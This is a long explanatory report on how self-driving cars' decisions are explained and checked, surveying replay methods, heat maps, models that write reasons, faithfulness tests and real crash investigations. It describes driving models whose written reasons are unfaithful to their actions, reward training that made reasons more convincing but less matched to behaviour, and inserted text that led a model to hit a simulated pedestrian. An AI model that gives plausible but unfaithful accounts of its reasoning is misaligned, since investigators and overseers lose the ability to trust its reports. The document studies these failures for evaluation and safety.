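*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that ranks the causes of an action by how much they seem to matter. CEMA first rolls the scene back to a point before the action. It then simulates the scene forward many times (100 in the paper's tests), varying what the other road users do, and looks for factors that tend to go with the action across the simulations.

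In one test scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the self-driving car and slowed down, and the car changed lanes. CEMA gave two kinds of reason for this. To find the car's purpose, it compared simulations in which the car changed lanes with those in which it didn't, and found the biggest difference in the time needed to reach the destination. To find what had prompted the lane change, it fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the change from the other vehicles' behaviour. The best predictors included the other vehicle's slower speed and its deceleration.

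For the imagined crash, CEMA might simulate 50 worlds in which the cyclist keeps coming and 50 in which she turns off (all numbers here are invented). If the car swerves in 2 of the first 50 and 45 of the others, CEMA would identify the cyclist as a strong cause of the car staying in its lane.

CEMA's answers matched experts' explanations in all four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. In a version with 20 vehicles, it picked out the right factors from 180 possible ones, most of them irrelevant. It also identified the causes correctly with far fewer than 100 simulations. The researchers wrote each question in code by hand, and used a fixed grammar program to write the answers because a neural text generator might invent things.

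CEMA would have missed the late label in the imagined crash. It considered only the vehicles' speeds, accelerations and manoeuvres, so it could not have identified a delay inside perception as a cause. Its tests also assumed that the car had complete information about the vehicles' positions and movements, and they used a modular planner whose predictions could drive the simulation. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) instead builds a causal diagram of the computation that produces the decision. This diagram could include internal steps, but Gyevnar and colleagues argue that such diagrams can grow too large to handle in busy, changing traffic.

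A replay is only as reliable as its simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can be accurate for one way of driving and wrong for another, because an unusual manoeuvre may provoke human reactions that nobody modelled. Replaying an earlier brake is fairly safe, since the physics is simple and the child has no time to react, but replaying a swerve requires a guess about what the cyclist would have done.

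### Heat maps

For a neural network, the most common method is an attribution map, a picture that shows which parts of an image influenced the output. The usual technique takes one output, such as braking strength *y*, and calculates the gradient ∂*y*/∂*x*_i, which measures how much *y* would change if pixel *x*_i changed slightly. The software calculates the gradients backwards through the network's layers, then highlights the influential areas of the image. Attention maps look similar, but they show the weights the network used when combining parts of the image.

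A map made 0.3 seconds after the child appeared might highlight the edge of the van. That would suggest that something there affected the braking, but it wouldn't show whether the network had detected a child, a shadow or a wing mirror. A highlight over the cyclist would be just as ambiguous, because she might have been a reason to stay in lane or a reason to slow down unrelated to the child.

Gradients also measure the effect of small changes, whereas people who ask about causes usually mean large ones. Suppose the braking command is *y* = min(1, 2*c*), where *c* is the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian, from 0 to 1. When *c* is 0.8, the car is braking as hard as it can, so slightly more or less evidence makes no difference. The gradient is zero and the pedestrian would not show up on a map of the gradients, even though the car would not brake at all without evidence of a pedestrian.

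Omeiza, who had worked on heat maps before his thesis, objects mainly that passengers can't understand them or get a clear message from them in time to act. He also cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that some techniques produce spurious maps. Heat maps are probably more useful to engineers, who can use them to spot oddities quickly. If the maps for hundreds of braking decisions highlight the road surface and never pedestrians, that is worth investigating by other means.

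### Readable concepts inside the network

A developer can also build a network that plans from concepts people understand. One part converts the images into a short list of these concepts, such as "pedestrian in path: yes", "oncoming cyclist: yes" and "adjacent lane free: no", and another part plans from that list alone. The investigator can then change "oncoming cyclist" to "no" and rerun the planning part, which is a counterfactual replay that doesn't need a simulator.

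With this restriction, the planner can't react to anything the list leaves out. Someone in a wheelchair pulling a trailer, for example, might appear only as "unknown object". Developers are therefore tempted to give the planner other information as well, as Waymo does.

The concepts can also describe the car's own intentions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested a driving model that produced descriptions of simple movements, such as braking or steering, before it produced a path. The error was the average distance between the vehicle's real path over about six seconds and the best of six predicted paths. In a small model with no route information, describing the movements first increased the error slightly, from 0.971 m to 0.988 m. In a larger model, it reduced the error from 0.976 m to 0.927 m. So readable steps need not reduce accuracy, at least in large models.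 But "brake" only describes what the car is about to do and doesn't explain why.

### Models that write out their reasons

Driving models can now give reasons in ordinary language. The idea goes back at least to BDD-X, a 2018 collection of human-written explanations of what drivers did. Wayve developed it further with its LINGO models. LINGO-1, from 2023, commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not control the car, so its comments were an observer's account. LINGO-2, from 2024, both drove and commented, so its stated reasons could be connected to its actions, though this was not certain.

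The training data for such models was often poor. *Alpamayo-R1* describes explanations that were vague ("should be cautious") or cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some referred to events that had not yet happened, because whoever wrote them had watched the whole video. NVIDIA's researchers therefore prepared 700,000 short clips with explanations in a stricter form, which they call a "chain of causation". Each explanation had to name a specific driving decision and its causes. In the automated part of the process, another AI model looked for those causes only in the two seconds before the decision, then used the next six seconds to confirm what the vehicle did.

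The resulting model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short reason. A separate part then produces a path for the next six seconds or so. In the imagined crash, the reason might be "Brake in lane because a child is emerging from behind the van and a cyclist is approaching in the opposite lane." On a test vehicle, the process took 99 milliseconds. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time, which uses up 1.2 m of the 3 m to spare in the imagined crash.

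NVIDIA compared the model with one trained on the same clips without the reasons, in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The model that wrote reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the other model. It came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%, but that difference is about one scenario and well within the margin of error. The improvement in staying on the road looks real, but it may have come from training on the reasons, in which case the path might not depend on the particular words the model writes.

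NVIDIA trained the model to give better reasons by first teaching it to imitate examples and then rewarding it for different things in turn.

| Training | Grade for reasoning (0 to 5) | Reason matches path (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

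When NVIDIA rewarded only its model's reasoning, the written reasons became much more convincing, but the car's actions were less likely to match them. In one example from before this training, the model's reasoning called for the car to stop at a junction and then accelerate, but the planned path had it stop halfway and never set off again. Judging the model by its explanations alone would have overstated its improvement. Adding a reward for actions that matched the reasoning solved most of the problem.

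Neither score measures whether the stated reason caused the action. For the reasoning grade, another AI model compared the written reason with a reference answer for the same scene. The people or software that wrote the reference had no access to the driving model's internal workings, so a high grade means the reason is what a sensible observer would have said. For the matching score, a simple program checked whether the path contained the movements the reason described, so "braking for the child" passes if the car brakes, even if it braked for a van.

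The model's design makes such a gap possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of the model that produces the path uses the images, the car's motion and the instructions as well as the written reason. A path could therefore depend mostly on the images and little on the reason.

### From the laboratory to the car

In January 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable values a network learns in training). IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Alpamayo allows cars to "explain their driving decisions". According to the same report, the models are meant as teachers, not to run directly in vehicles. Developers use them to train smaller models for the car. If the smaller model doesn't give reasons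 for its decisions, a company could still ask the teacher to explain a crash, but the teacher would be explaining another model's decision.

NVIDIA was still working on the size problem in November 2026, when it published *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*. Its largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* dates its release to 4 August 2026. The model can take in images from seven cameras and answer questions about the scene as well as write reasons, so an investigator could ask it whether it had registered a cyclist. NVIDIA reports scores of 79.2 on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, and 0.433 on its own reasoning test.

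In simulation, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 over 913 scenes. If NVIDIA still defines the score as it did in 2025, the model drove an average of 1.5 km before leaving the road or coming too close to someone. The 2025 model averaged 0.5 km, but on 75 scenes chosen for their difficulty, so the two figures aren't comparable.

A car may not need to write reasons to drive well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Alpamayo 1. Its developers trained it in under a day on a single machine with eight processors, and report that it beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. The model is too small to include the kind of language model that writes Alpamayo's reasons. The result comes from one simulator and was reported by the developers themselves, but it suggests that regulators can't count on competition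 to produce cars that explain themselves. If models that don't write reasons are cheaper and drive as well, companies will have little commercial incentive to choose ones that do.

KE:SAI also notes that NVIDIA released the Alpamayo 1 model but not its 80,000 hours of training data or the full training method. Outside researchers can therefore run the model and study the reasons it gives, but they can't tell which training examples led to them.

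### What still works on an end-to-end model

End-to-end models rule out some of these methods and make others harder.

| Method | Does it work on an end-to-end model? |
|---|---|
| Tracing the records | Only as far as the developer has added readable outputs |
| A separate explainer, as in SAX | Yes, but it describes the car from outside |
| Checking conduct against rules | Yes, if another source supplies the positions and speeds of everyone involved |
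| Counterfactual replay | Yes, with altered sensor data and repeated runs |
| Heat maps | Yes, with access to the network's internal values |
| Readable concepts | Only if the developer built them in, and only in full if the plan depends on nothing else |
| Written reasons | Only if the developer trained the model to produce them |

Replay is the most useful of these methods for establishing a cause, but it takes more work here than in a modular car, where the investigator can delete the cyclist from a list of objects. Here, the investigator has to remove her from the camera images and fill the gap with believable road. The network may react to any smudge left by the edit.

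Once the car leaves its original path, it also needs views that its cameras never recorded. NVIDIA's simulator builds a three-dimensional scene from the recording and generates new views from it. In the 2025 tests, the researchers ignored any event in which the car had strayed more than 4 m from its recorded path, because the images might not be reliable. A swerve into the next lane moves a car about 3 m sideways, which is close to that limit. The other road users in those tests also kept to their recorded paths whatever the car did, so in a replay of the swerve, the cyclist would ride straight into the car without braking.

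Some models are partly random. Alpamayo starts each path from random noise, so it can produce different paths from identical images. A single replay in which the car swerves therefore proves very little. The investigator would have to run the scene perhaps a hundred times with the cyclist and a hundred times without her, and compare how often the car swerved. They might find that her presence cut the chance of a swerve from 60% to 3%. That would be a good explanation of how the model behaves in such a street. To reproduce what it did that day, the investigator would also need the random numbers it used, which the company would have to have stored.

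## How can an explanation be checked, and does it help the people who receive it?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names the factors that produced the decision. Suppose that just before the imagined crash, the car had written "Brake in lane because a cyclist is approaching." This explanation could be unfaithful even though there was a cyclist, the car did brake in its lane, and most people would find the reason sensible, because something other than the cyclist may have made the car stay in its lane.

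### How a plausible explanation can be false

One cause is that a person or program explaining a decision afterwards starts from what the car did, and can usually find something in the scene that would justify it. Another cause is that the explanation comes from a component that didn't make the decision, such as the separate tree in Omeiza's work or a teacher model that explains a smaller model's driving.

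Having the same model write its reason before it plans the path doesn't solve the problem, because the path may still depend mostly on the camera images rather than on the written reason. The model might mention the cyclist in its reason but plan the path from a learned habit of never crossing the centre line. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, warns that such reasoning can look coherent but have no causal link to the final decision.

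*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts the text that a model writes before it answers as faithful only if the text identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. If the cyclist and the habit both kept the car in its lane, a reason that mentions only the cyclist is incomplete.

### Three tests

The simplest test of an attribution map, or heat map, is to replace the network's weights, the values it learned in training, with random numbers. A map that explains the network should then change completely. If it still highlights a cyclist as it did before, it probably depends on the image and not on anything the network learned.

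*Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) applied this test to networks that interpret moving clouds of three-dimensional points, the kind of data lidar produces. After the researchers randomised the final part of the network, the map from their method had a correlation of 0.12 with its original map. The map from an older method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, still had a correlation of 0.81. An investigator should not rely on a method that fails this test. A method that passes may still highlight the wrong thing, because the test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights.

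Another test removes the factor that the explanation cites and checks whether the action changes. *SPHINX* (2026) applied this test to a 13-frame steering sequence, masking the regions that its explanations cited and then random regions of the same size. It concluded that only the cited regions were necessary for the steering decision. However, thirteen frames is a very small sample, and random regions are a weak comparison because they may cover sky or buildings. A fairer comparison would remove another road user whom the explanation doesn't mention.

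An example with invented figures shows why the comparison matters. Researchers take 100 scenes in which a car has explained its action. When they remove the factor the explanation cited, the action changes in 70 scenes. When they remove a similar factor it didn't cite, the action changes in 45. The 70% figure alone would overstate the accuracy of the explanations, because this planner also reacts to many factors they don't cite. Being cited raises the chance that a factor mattered by only 25 percentage points.

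The 45 scenes are also a problem in themselves because each explanation left out something that affected the action. The 30 scenes in which removing the cited factor changed nothing are harder to interpret. As in a replay, a second factor may have been enough to produce the same action.

The third test applies to models that write a reason before they plan a path. Researchers keep the images the same, change the written reason and check whether the path changes to match. They also need to try a paraphrase of the original reason, because new wording can shift the path slightly even when the meaning hasn't changed.

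### What the tests found in driving models

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models on about 50,000 driving scenes, leaving out different inputs each time. Most of the models received camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent path and route. A model trained to write reasons scored 92.56 out of 100 for the paths it planned over three seconds. One trained without reasons scored 92.58, and one with neither reasons nor camera images scored 92.92. When the researchers instead removed the text description from the model that wrote reasons, its score fell to 54.56.

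They also replaced the decision in the written reason with an incompatible one from another scene. The score hardly changed (92.39), although a car that followed the new reason should have driven badly. These models had apparently learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, which is usually a good guess for the next three seconds but a bad one when a child steps out from behind a van.

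Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested three other models in a simulator at Uber. One of them, ORION, appeared very faithful because its written intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a reason that ORION had written while braking and inserted it repeatedly during a drive on an empty road. The inserted text shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 m. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% and 0.43 m), and replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over nearly doubled the average shortening to 0.85 m. The text affected ORION's driving through something other than its meaning, so the earlier agreement probably arose because the text and the path both depended on the same images.

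Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the NVIDIA model that writes a short causal reason, behaved very differently. When the researchers inserted a reason about a pedestrian who wasn't there, the car travelled 14.9 m less than usual over the next 5.9 seconds. They then put a real pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text to the effect that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without that text, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials with it. With the same text, it hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four trials, but always stopped for a parked car that filled the lane.

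Nguyen and colleagues caution that the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real driving instead. Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reason moved its path by up to 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m. The reason therefore affected the path, but at most about a fifth as much as the images did.

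They also checked whether each model went in the direction, left or right, that its reason indicated. The table combines these results with those from Uber.

| Model | Does the path match the reason? | Does changing the reason's meaning change the path? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Usually, for speed (74% to 100%) | Hardly at all |
| AutoVLA | Usually, for direction (187 of 202 scenes) | Slightly |
| Alpamayo R1 | No better than chance, for direction (59 of 121) | Yes, but inconsistently |
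| Alpamayo 1.5 | No better than chance, for direction (71 of 155) | Yes, moderately |

The models whose reasons best match their actions are those whose reasons influence their actions least, so a regulator who checked only for a match would approve the wrong models. Alpamayo may score poorly because its reasons affect its speed more than its steering. The measure may also be unfair to it, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right still ends up to the right of where it started.

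In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided that problem by having people judge 150 pairs, each made up of a reason given by Alpamayo 1.5 and the path it planned. The judges rejected 50 of the reasons, 43 because the scene didn't support them. In one case, the "lead vehicle" was in the next lane. The path failed to carry out 26 of the 100 sound reasons, so 74 of the 150 pairs, about half, had a sound reason and a path that matched it. One person labelled most of the pairs and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so the figures may not reflect ordinary driving.

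Seven of the 26 paths that didn't match a sound reason were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A monitor in the car could therefore treat a mismatch as a warning, although the monitor Yu and colleagues built raised many false alarms.

Asking the model what it would have done if the cyclist hadn't been there is a poor substitute for replaying the scene without her. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on 7,285 questions of this general kind. The models had to distinguish, for instance, between a green light that is the reason a car is moving and a pedestrian on the pavement who would matter only if she stepped out. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four of the 13 did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no better at planning a suitable path for the changed scene.

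Language models that don't drive have similar problems. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which biasing cues shifted models' answers by up to 36%, although the models' written reasoning never mentioned the cues. *RFEval* (2026) found that faithfulness varies a lot between models and tasks, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

### Training models to pass

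NVIDIA had already reduced mismatches between reason and action by rewarding its model when the two agreed. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) went further by training a second model, called Pinocchio, to check each step from the scene to the written description, then to the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. They rewarded a driving model when Pinocchio found the steps consistent. On about 20,000 German scenes, this training raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 27.7% to 61.4%, while rewarding only accurate paths raised it to 43.4%. The extra consistency came with slightly less accurate paths, with an average error of 4.32 m instead of 4.17 m.

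Better consistency makes an explanation easier to use, since an investigator can at least rule out reasons that contradict the car's behaviour. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce perfectly consistent text while computing its path some other way. Their evidence is also weakened because they trained Pinocchio on labels from Google's Gemini model, then used Gemini to judge the results. Gemini agreed with most human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the step, but the driving model may have learned to produce output that Gemini rated well even where most annotators disagreed with Gemini.

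*RFEval* reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can also make language models' reasoning less faithful. In one family of models, a common reward for reasoning was slightly higher on average when the reasoning and the answer disagreed.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a more basic objection to tests that examine only text and behaviour. Deciding and explaining are separate computations, and the second may use no information about what caused the first. A model that wrote "child" whenever it braked near one could pass many of these tests, but its explanation would be a guess about why it braked. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the real cause of the decision and see whether the change reaches the computation that writes the explanation.

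A model that acts on its written reasons will also act on mistaken ones, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a trade-off. In the Uber tests, Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck on an empty suburban road. It failed to finish that route in all four trials, but finished every time when the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate. A separate safety layer could limit the damage by vetoing some paths, but then the written reasons would no longer explain everything the car does.

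### Why edge cases are hardest to check

All of these tests need many examples, and edge cases provide few. In the invented example, the 25-point difference came from 100 scenes. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so citing a factor clearly adds some information. With ten scenes and the same percentages, the margin is roughly 42 points. The true difference could be anywhere from −17 to 67 points, so the explanations might add no information.

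Testing on ordinary streets doesn't solve this, because explanations tend to be worse in harder situations. In the sample that Yu and colleagues labelled, 61 of Alpamayo's 75 reasons for keeping to its lane were sound, but only 16 of its 42 reasons for changing lanes and three of its eight reasons for giving way were. A company could truthfully report a high average from quiet roads, but the child's parents would learn very little from it.

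To create rare cases, Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 real scenes. Their model gave a suitable reason and a matching response in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo's reason was to yield, but its path steered without slowing down. None of the models had trained on generated images, which may partly explain the low scores. Even so, the results don't show that written reasons can already be relied on in emergencies.

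For a single crash, it is better to test the explanation on that event by replaying it without the cyclist and then with a different written reason. This shows whether the explanation holds for that crash, even if nobody knows how often the car's explanations are right elsewhere.

### What explanations do for people

In most experiments, researchers have asked people about trust and comfort, usually in a simulator. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked automatically. People who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. People preferred hearing only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") and drove better with it. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so people may not prefer the message that keeps them safest.

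The timing of an explanation also affects how people respond to it. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), 32 people rode in a simulated automated car that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Explanations given beforehand were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. In the imagined crash, the car has about a second, so it can't explain its action beforehand in the kind of event where people would most want it to.

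Explanations can also reveal that a car is making mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza gave 39 people simulated rides with either vague explanations or specific ones that exposed errors in the car's perception. Passengers became more anxious as the error rate rose, but their wish to take control did not differ significantly between the low and high error rates. That anxiety seems reasonable, but a company that measured success by how calm its passengers felt would have a reason to make its explanations vaguer.

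In other cases the explanation itself is wrong. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car's explanations were sometimes mistaken. Mistakes made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. People also rated the car's driving lower, although it was identical. They evidently judge the driving partly by the explanation, which suggests that a fluent explanation could make bad driving look better.

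A false message can endanger other road users. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 60 people crossed a virtual road in front of cars with a display that lit up when the car was about to give way. The first time the display lit up and the car didn't stop, 35% of them walked into the road. The pedestrians had learned to trust the display more than the car's movement, even though the display only signalled what the car was about to do and didn't explain why.

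Explanations may have less effect on blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with a total of 1,153 people on harm caused by AI systems. A system's explainability did not affect how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. This somewhat eases the worry that companies will use explanations to deflect blame. But an explanation that emphasised the child's mistake might still deflect it, and people who imagine a harm may react differently from those who have suffered one.

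People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations are true. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues asked 382 people to judge explanations of self-driving cars' behaviour. Participants rated those that gave the car a purpose, such as "to reach the exit", significantly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened otherwise. Yet counterfactual claims are the ones an investigator can test directly by replay.

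### Reassurance and warranted trust

These studies show that explanations can change how people feel about a car. Trust is warranted only if it depends on how well the car drives. To test whether it does, researchers would have to show people a car that drives well and one that drives badly, each with and without explanations. Suppose people rate their trust in both cars at 4 out of 7 without explanations. If explanations raise both ratings to 5, they have merely reassured people. If they raise the good car's rating to 5 and lower the bad car's to 3, they have helped people tell the two apart. A study that tests only one car cannot distinguish these results.

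The passenger's live message and the investigator's later analysis also have to meet different standards. "Stopping for a pedestrian" is good enough for a passenger even if it leaves out half the causes, as long as it is not false about anything the passenger might act on. An investigator needs the missing causes too. Omeiza designed his explanations for passengers, and says that explanations can help investigators when they are comprehensive and guaranteed to be correct and faithful.

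After a crash, the car's message to the passenger will probably be in the log, and it can easily be confused with an explanation of what caused the crash. The message is good evidence of what the car told the passenger, but its account of why the car hit the child is only a hypothesis, which the investigator should test like any other.

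## What have explanations contributed to real crash investigations?

In the best-documented crashes so far, investigators had logs, video and the company's account of its own software, but no written reasons produced by the car that they could test. Investigators could still often establish why a vehicle did what it did. How much they learned depended partly on whether the software worked in stages that people could read, and partly on who held the data and what they chose to share.

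### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at a place with no crossing. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

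Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a large set of data from the trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The table summarizes the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
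| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

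The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of its past positions and usually treated it as stationary. If the label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane like other traffic. The designers had not accounted for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had not corrected the problem after its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

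The car could have stopped in time without braking hard. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 20 m/s and was about 74 m from where it hit Herzberg. Braking at 2.7 m/s², roughly what a driver might use for a red light, would have been enough.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If a collision was still unavoidable within the system's braking limits after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

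A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second pause would have done little good unless Uber had also relaxed its limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the pause began. Within those limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The local police calculated that the car could physically brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m once the brakes had taken hold.

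The investigators could work back from the labels to the company's decisions. They found that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated, and that it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

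The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

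The investigators compared Uber's speed data with the Volvo's own recorders and found that they agreed. They had no independent source for the labels, which explained more than any other part of the record but came from Uber, the company under investigation.

Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber said the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), which is credible given how gentle the braking needed to be. The NTSB also sought changes beyond Uber, recommending that NHTSA impose a requirement on anyone who tests a developmental system (NHTSA, 2020). US law bars the NTSB's report as evidence in claims for damages, so Herzberg's family could not have used it in such a lawsuit.

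### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then tried to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate a crash in which one of its robotaxis hit a woman after another car had struck her. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the findings. The robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. After its own collision with her, it wrongly classified the impact as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

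Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident and that the woman fell out of view of its lidar-based detection. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian 6* lists three errors. The software did not detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong.

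The car registered the collision but responded as if it were a sideswipe. Someone who saw only the video might have thought that the car had failed to notice the collision. Pulling over after a sideswipe makes sense because it clears the road, but the car needed to make sure nobody was underneath before it moved. Better collision sensors alone might not have fixed this problem.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In a description of the defect quoted by NHTSA, Cruise said the vehicles might pull over after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground.

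Exponent also compared the robotaxi with a human driver and concluded that an attentive driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. This comparison concerns judgment after the collision and does not require an estimate of reaction time.

None of this explains what Cruise told the authorities. On 3 October, the company met several of them and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the car dragging the pedestrian. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct. The firm found that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems hindered or prevented regulators from seeing it. Bloomberg News, cited by Fortune, found that Cruise had initially told some regulators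 only that the car stopped after hitting her.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at the meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise could have disclosed it using the video it already had, without knowing anything about misclassified impacts.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the consequences for Cruise: the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Quinn Emanuel said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General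 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Outsiders learned most of this from reviews that the company had commissioned. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote an independent analysis of the crash, but most of his references are to the same two reviews, and the published version of Exponent's review is redacted. Cruise did not publish the reviews entirely by choice. Cruise (2024) acknowledged in a filing that a California judge had ordered it to submit the Quinn Emanuel report with its proposed settlement.

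### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the regulator opened its investigation because of a media report about a car in Atlanta.

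Austin's school district later documented 19 cases. In one, according to the district's account quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car passed just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped operating during school bus pick-up and drop-off times.

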